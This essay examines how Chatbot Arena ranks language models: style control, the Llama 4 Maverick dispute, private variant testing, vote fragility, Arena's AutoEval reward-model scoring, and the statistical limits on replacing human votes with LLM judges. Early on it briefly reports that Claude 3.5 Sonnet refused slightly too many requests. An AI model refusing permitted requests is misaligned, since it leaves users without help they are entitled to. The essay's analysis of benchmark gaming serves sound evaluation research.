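Before the correction, five models shared sixth place on all prompts, so a modest change in score could move a model many places. Still, the two small models fell a long way. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, written after GPT-4o mini reached the top three, compared its winning answers with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini used many lists and line breaks, and Claude refused slightly too many requests. Style control adjusts for the lists but not the refusals.

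In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emoji and emotional tone. Arena's text leaderboard now applies style control by default, according to the tracking site LLM Reference.

Style control can remove real differences in quality along with bias. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer answers and get more of them right, so the correction could take away credit it deserves. Only an experiment that varies length while keeping the content fixed could show how much.

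### When judges and voters share a taste

A judge can agree with voters because both favor long, well-formatted answers. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes answers a standard deviation longer. Voters would prefer that model 56% of the time, by LMSYS's estimate. A judge that always picked the longer answer would also rank it first, so the two rankings would match perfectly without either reflecting a difference in quality.

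People and models seem to share such tastes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of whether models behave as intended.

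One check is to compare a judge with Arena's ranking before and after style control. AlpacaEval's uncorrected ranking correlated at 0.94 with Arena's raw votes in Dubois and colleagues' data, but at only 0.81 with the style-controlled ranking that Xu, Ruis and colleagues used. The two studies covered different models, so style may explain only part of the difference.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for what it called an experimental chat version (quoted in Willison, 2025). The score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, but it belonged to a different model from the one developers could download.

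In an April 8 statement that Willison also reproduces, Arena responded that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection and promised to test the public version. Meta said in its defense that it experiments with all sorts of versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena didn't expressly forbid customized models and that Meta had entered this one under a name ending in "Experimental".

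The public version ranked about 32nd, according to Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Style control had lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. So the features Arena measured probably explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. Voters may have liked something else about the experimental version, such as its tone, or it may have given better answers.

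### Private tests and unequal data

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private models on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. A company could test many variants, publish the best and withdraw the rest. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they disclose this interest.

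The best of several variants' scores is probably inflated by luck, even if the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped. They did, at about ±21 points each, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places.

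With margins of ±21 points, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave larger boosts, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed, and put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone would produce a similar boost, about 14 points for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each. This boost from luck also shrinks as new votes come in after the release.

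Real differences between variants don't fade. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better on different tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is right if the variant that voters like best is also the most useful. But if it is only wordier or more flattering, private testing lets companies select for the tastes that make the votes unreliable. Willison complained that Arena's first reply, on social media, didn't address the practice of picking the best of many variants.

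Arena's policy of April 2026 still allows any company to test several variants privately and withdraw them. If a privately tested model is later released, its score counts as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The new votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't stop a company from choosing the variant that best suits voters' tastes. A company that lists a model before its general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that Arena publish every private score and limit companies to, for example, three variants at a time.

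Their other main complaint is that Arena's data is spread unevenly among companies. Each battle sends a real user's prompt to the companies whose models take part, so companies whose models appear more often collect more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Some OpenAI or Google models appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with about 3% for models from the startup Reka.

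Arena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the smaller one covers only fully open-source models. With other downloadable models included, Singh and colleagues' count rises to 38.6%. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Its reweighting can keep this from distorting the scores, but the companies that make those models still receive the extra prompts.

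To test how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data. As Arena's share of the training examples rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues rely on Arena-Hard's 98.6% correlation with Arena, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena's own prompts. The experiment shows that the data improve a model judge's ratings on Arena-like prompts, but how much they would raise a score based on human votes is unknown.

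### Two votes out of 57,477

Even when every vote is honest, removing a few can change which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Checking every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. This method can miss a smaller set, but every change they found is real because they recalculated the ranking without those votes.

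| Data | Judged by | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, text | LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena, images | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Arena, web development | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.171% |
| Arena, search | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.253% |
| MT-Bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

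The two decisive text votes were losses by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to Vicuna 13B and StripedHyena Nous 7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it moved ahead of the January 2024 version. A vote's pull on a Bradley–Terry score is the difference between the result and the prediction, so upsets like these have the most influence. A loss by a model with a 95% chance of winning pulls its score down nearly twice as hard as a loss to an equal rival. Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that people who cast such votes may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention.

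This fragility comes from how close the leaders are. Suppose A beats B in 5,010 of 10,000 votes. Removing 21 of A's wins, or 0.21% of the votes, puts B ahead. With a million votes and the same 50.1% share, it takes 2,001 removals, which is still about 0.2%. More votes make it clearer who is ahead, but they barely change the share that must be removed, because that depends on the percentage lead.

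The result is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody picks out the most damaging votes and removes them, and two models this close are practically tied. Arena now publishes rank spreads, which show such ties. But Huang and colleagues also found cases where removing a few votes made a model lose its place as sole leader, even in a ranking that took margins of error into account.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is sturdier than Arena because of its expert raters and carefully written questions. The raters can't be the whole reason, since MT-Bench is also much sturdier when an LLM does the judging. MT-Bench also has only six models and a wider gap at the top. Neither human nor LLM verdicts were consistently more fragile.

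### Votes without a settled preference

A vote may not express a preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever stands out. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains models on people's choices, and the argument applies equally to rankings based on them.

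Their evidence comes from two sets of ratings on 100-point scales. In one, PRISM, people sometimes rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once, and 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these ratings as reflecting no real preference. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They think this rater may have seen the answer first as balanced and later as evasive.

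Of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges, they put 25 in the first group and 14 in the second. Because these ratings were already known to be inconsistent, the proportions don't show that more than half of all ratings are empty.

Arena's votes may suffer less from this problem. Visitors choose between two answers instead of placing one on a scale, and they can declare a tie if they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But the leading models' answers are often about equally good, and it is hard to check whether preferences are stable in those cases because the same visitor rarely judges the same pair twice.

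People without a preference distort the rankings little if they vote at random, but more if they all rely on the same cue, such as length or neat formatting. In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Inconsistent raters erred systematically, giving ratings 13 points lower on average than consistent raters did. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

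### What votes offer that judges don't

Arena's strongest advantage is that visitors keep writing new prompts, which a model can't have memorized during training as it might the questions of a fixed test. LMSYS sorted early prompts into about 600 topics, from poetry to database queries, and the largest made up only 1% of the total. Some topics separated models better than others. GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B 96.7% of the time on 30 prompts about programming games in Python, compared with 53.3% on movie recommendations, though the judge was GPT-4 Turbo.

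The voters are also real users, and many ask questions they want answered. They can tell whether an answer solved their problem, while a judge that sees only the text has to guess. But LMSYS expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, so they may not represent office workers or patients. It also warned that the votes measure helpfulness, not safety.

Unlike LLM judges, human voters don't share a model family with the models they compare, and their votes don't have any model's preferences built in. Their mistakes are therefore more likely to differ from those of LLM judges, so a disagreement between the two is worth investigating even when the voters are wrong.

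## Arena AutoEval: a model trained to predict votes

Human votes accumulate slowly, so the rankings on a new leaderboard can stay uncertain for a long time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th within the margins of error.

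On July 30, 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score in under an hour. The votes come from a reward model, which is trained on human choices to score each answer and predict which one people will prefer. Arena labels the results "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

### How two scores become a vote

Arena's reward model reads a prompt and one answer and returns a single number. If answers A and B get scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

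P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry curve again, but the scores belong to single answers instead of whole models. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.8, A has a 60% chance of winning the vote. Reward models like this are usually trained to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to real votes, and Arena has millions of votes. Only the difference between two scores matters, so scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

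AutoEval then works in four steps:

1. Arena samples real prompts from live battles, along with the answers that people saw.
2. It keeps one answer and has the new model write a replacement for the other.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and the formula turns the scores into a fractional vote, such as 0.6 for the new model and 0.4 for its opponent.
4. Arena combines these fractional votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates the new model's score by its usual method.

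Suppose human votes put an opponent at 1450, and the new model's fractional votes against it average 55%. The new model's score is then 1450 + 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 1485.

Fractional votes preserve the size of a lead. If the reward model gives the new model a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, whole votes would make it undefeated, with an infinite Bradley–Terry score, while fractional votes put it 70 points ahead. This lead is accurate only if the probabilities are. If the reward model predicts 70% where people split 60–40, the calculated lead is 147 points instead of 70.

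The reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the scores, and its preferences on a prompt can't form a cycle. The new model also gets the same kinds of prompts and opponents as it would on the live site.

### Arena's test on later models

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score all the new models released after that date. The rank correlation between its scores and those from live votes was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell well within the live scores' margins of error.

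Arena also checked pairs drawn from more than 40 models. AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. When the gap was within 5 points, the live votes themselves didn't establish a reliable order to predict.

The results on pairs are more impressive than the correlation, because a model with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of votes, and one with a 15-point lead wins 52.2%. With a Spearman correlation of 0.98 across 40 models, a typical model can still be about two places out of position.

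AutoEval can be this precise partly because fractional votes contain less random noise than human votes. In an even contest, 1,000 human votes give a margin of error of about ±22 points. If the fractional votes vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.15, 1,000 of them give a margin of about ±6. But that margin doesn't include consistent errors by the reward model, such as underrating an unfamiliar style of answer. Arena published the test three months after the cutoff, so the test covers at most three months of change in models and voters.

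### What a model learns from votes

Arena's text reward model predicted votes 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 did as judges. Arena doesn't say whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. If the judges were right 60% of the time, a relative gain would put the reward model at 65–66%, and a gain in percentage points would put it at 68–70%.

Training helps because a general judge follows the criteria in its prompt, while Arena's visitors vote by criteria that nobody has written down. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used 9,615 chatbot replies rated by people to train 32 numerical vectors, which they placed in front of the prompt without changing the judge itself. With these vectors, the small Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people more than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did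 on bias, toxicity and personalization.

Written instructions can sometimes achieve much of what training does. When Janusko and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen model the raters' full guidelines, its agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from −0.40 to 0.76. Arena's voters have no guidelines to give a model, so their past votes are the best record of what they want.

A model trained on votes also learns the voters' mistakes. If voters favor long answers or overlook false claims, the model will give high scores to long or inaccurate answers. Two weeks before AutoEval, Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as preference, so it evidently doesn't consider votes enough to judge accuracy.

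Pooling the votes hides differences between people. A predicted 60% could mean that everyone is nearly undecided, or that 60% of voters strongly prefer one answer and the rest strongly prefer the other. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the choices of 32 individual annotators. Showing a model some of a person's earlier judgments and the reasons for them raised its accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points.

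### Correcting a judge with a few human votes

AutoEval scores a model before anyone has voted on it, so Arena can't yet know whether the reward model is biased for or against that model. A small sample of human votes can reveal such a bias. Suppose a judge compares a new model with its rivals on 10,000 prompts and gives it 58% of the wins. On another 500 prompts, people vote too, and the judge gives the new model 57% while people give it 52%. The judge was 5 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 53%:

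corrected win rate = judge's average on the large set + (people's average − judge's average on the small set)

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Its estimates are right on average however biased the judge is, as long as both sets are random samples of the same kind of prompts. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) multiplies both of the judge's averages by a weight between 0 and 1, so that a useless judge has no effect. (The paper's "autoevaluation" is a general method, not Arena's product.) In a test on image-recognition models, the correction made estimates as precise as about 50% more human labels would have. The automatic labels in that test were each model's own confidence in its answers.

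A few human votes can also show whether to correct a judge for a bias, such as a preference for long answers. If voters share that preference, correcting for it makes the judge worse at predicting their votes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) recommends testing each judge on each task. Among its fifteen judges, the cheap ones strongly favored long answers and the leading ones didn't.

### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

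Kim and colleagues found that judges tend to underrate models stronger than themselves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Two models get all of those right, plus some that the judge gets wrong, for totals of 85% and 90%. If the judge's answers serve as the key, the weaker model scores 95% and the stronger one 90%, because each model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

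Human labels can fix this, but the judge doesn't reduce the number of labels by much. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method can make a random sample of human labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times its size, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 labels are worth at most 133. More verdicts from the judge don't raise this limit.

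Their main theorem applies when the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge makes 10 mistakes in marking them. At best, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones. ρ² is then 0.44, and 100 human labels are worth 180. At worst, the judge accepts every answer. It still agrees with the human labels 90% of the time but doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, so high agreement alone doesn't guarantee any savings.

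A better judge can save more labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit for GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, and it stayed below two for all six models. Having the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped on MMLU, but the limit of two still holds for prediction-powered inference under a similar condition.

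### Does the theorem apply to preference votes?

Dorner and colleagues also analyze Arena-style contests, where a model's score is its win rate. Their theorem's factor-of-two limit applies here if the judge agrees with voters no more often than the new model wins. A strong new model might win 55% of its battles, so a judge that matches voters 65% of the time wouldn't meet this condition. The limit therefore usually doesn't apply in close contests.

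The general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies, and it is stricter for ordinary judges. If the two sides are evenly matched and the judge picks each side half the time, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus one. The table gives the resulting limits.

| Judge's agreement with voters | Correlation ρ | Most that 100 human votes can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 104 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 110 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 133 |
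| 85% | 0.7 | 196 |

Better judges can't fully solve this. If voters split 60–40 on every pair of answers, even the best possible judge falls in the table's first row and saves only about 4% of the votes.

The limit applies to methods that are guaranteed to be unbiased for every model. Such methods need fresh human votes on each model, because a judge's bias can change from model to model. AutoEval avoids the limit by giving up that guarantee and assuming that its reward model's errors on new models will be small. Arena's test supports this assumption for the models it covered. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings where there is plenty of data to train a specialized judge, as Arena has.

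Sargent and colleagues show how a site could keep the guarantee while using a judge. Their method, PP-Rank, corrects for uneven sampling of pairs by weighting each vote by one divided by the chance that the site would pick that pair. They tested it on ten models, with 10,000 simulated votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the judge had assessed. The squared error in the models' scores was 36% lower than with votes alone, about the same improvement as from 55% more votes. When they used only the judge, there was at least one pair of models for which the 90% confidence intervals never contained the true gap.

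The simulated voters were a reward model that always gave the same verdict on the same answers. Real voters are less predictable, so the gain on Arena would probably be smaller. Sargent and colleagues also prove that a site loses precision on a given pair if the chance of showing that pair to people falls to zero. In a separate simulation, the site cut its spending on model answers by 53% with a perfect judge, but by only 14% with a judge halfway between perfect and uninformative.

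### Changing tastes and new kinds of model

If Arena's voters start to prefer shorter answers, a reward model trained on last year's votes will consistently score long ones too high. Arena therefore trains on both old votes, which cover more cases, and recent ones, which reflect current preferences.

A judge can also become less accurate as the models it grades improve, even if people's tastes stay the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to tell right from wrong answers to competition mathematics. The training answers came from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems, and the test answers from mostly newer ones that solved 42–50%. Across nine combinations of judge and training method, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on the stronger models' answers. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised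 it by 0.3 to 7.6 points. These judges graded correctness, so the losses could be larger or smaller for a model that predicts preferences.

AutoEval could make larger errors on a new kind of model. For example, voters might like a model that asks a clarifying question before answering, but a reward model trained on few such replies might give it low scores. Arena would discover the error only when people voted, so it still needs a steady supply of human votes to check AutoEval's scores and retrain the reward model.

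### Developers who train toward the same predictor

Developers already use reward models to train language models. In LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with nine different reward models and then collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting models. A high reward-model score would therefore not have helped a model unless voters also preferred its answers.

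AutoEval removes that check until the human votes arrive. A developer can train a reward model on Arena's published votes and then train a language model to score highly on it. Arena's own reward model was trained on votes from the same public, so it may well overrate the same answers.

Suppose a predicted score is an answer's true appeal plus an independent error that varies as much as appeal does. If a developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, that answer will appear 2.5 standard deviations more appealing than average. Only half of that gain is real, because choosing the highest score favors errors as much as appeal. If Arena's reward model made the same errors, it would score the answer the full 2.5 above average, while people would notice an improvement of only 1.25.

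Developers can also tune models to human voters, as Meta did with the experimental Llama 4. But tuning to a reward model is faster and cheaper, and so is testing the results, since a variant can get a first score without human votes. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models from a large pool before a full live evaluation. Picking the best of many variants inflates these scores too, because variants that the reward model overrates are more likely to make the shortlist, even if nobody trained them to score well on it.

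Arena could look for this problem by measuring how much models' scores change when human scores replace AutoEval scores. If scores fell more for models whose developers trained on Arena's votes than for other models, training toward the predictor would be a likely cause.
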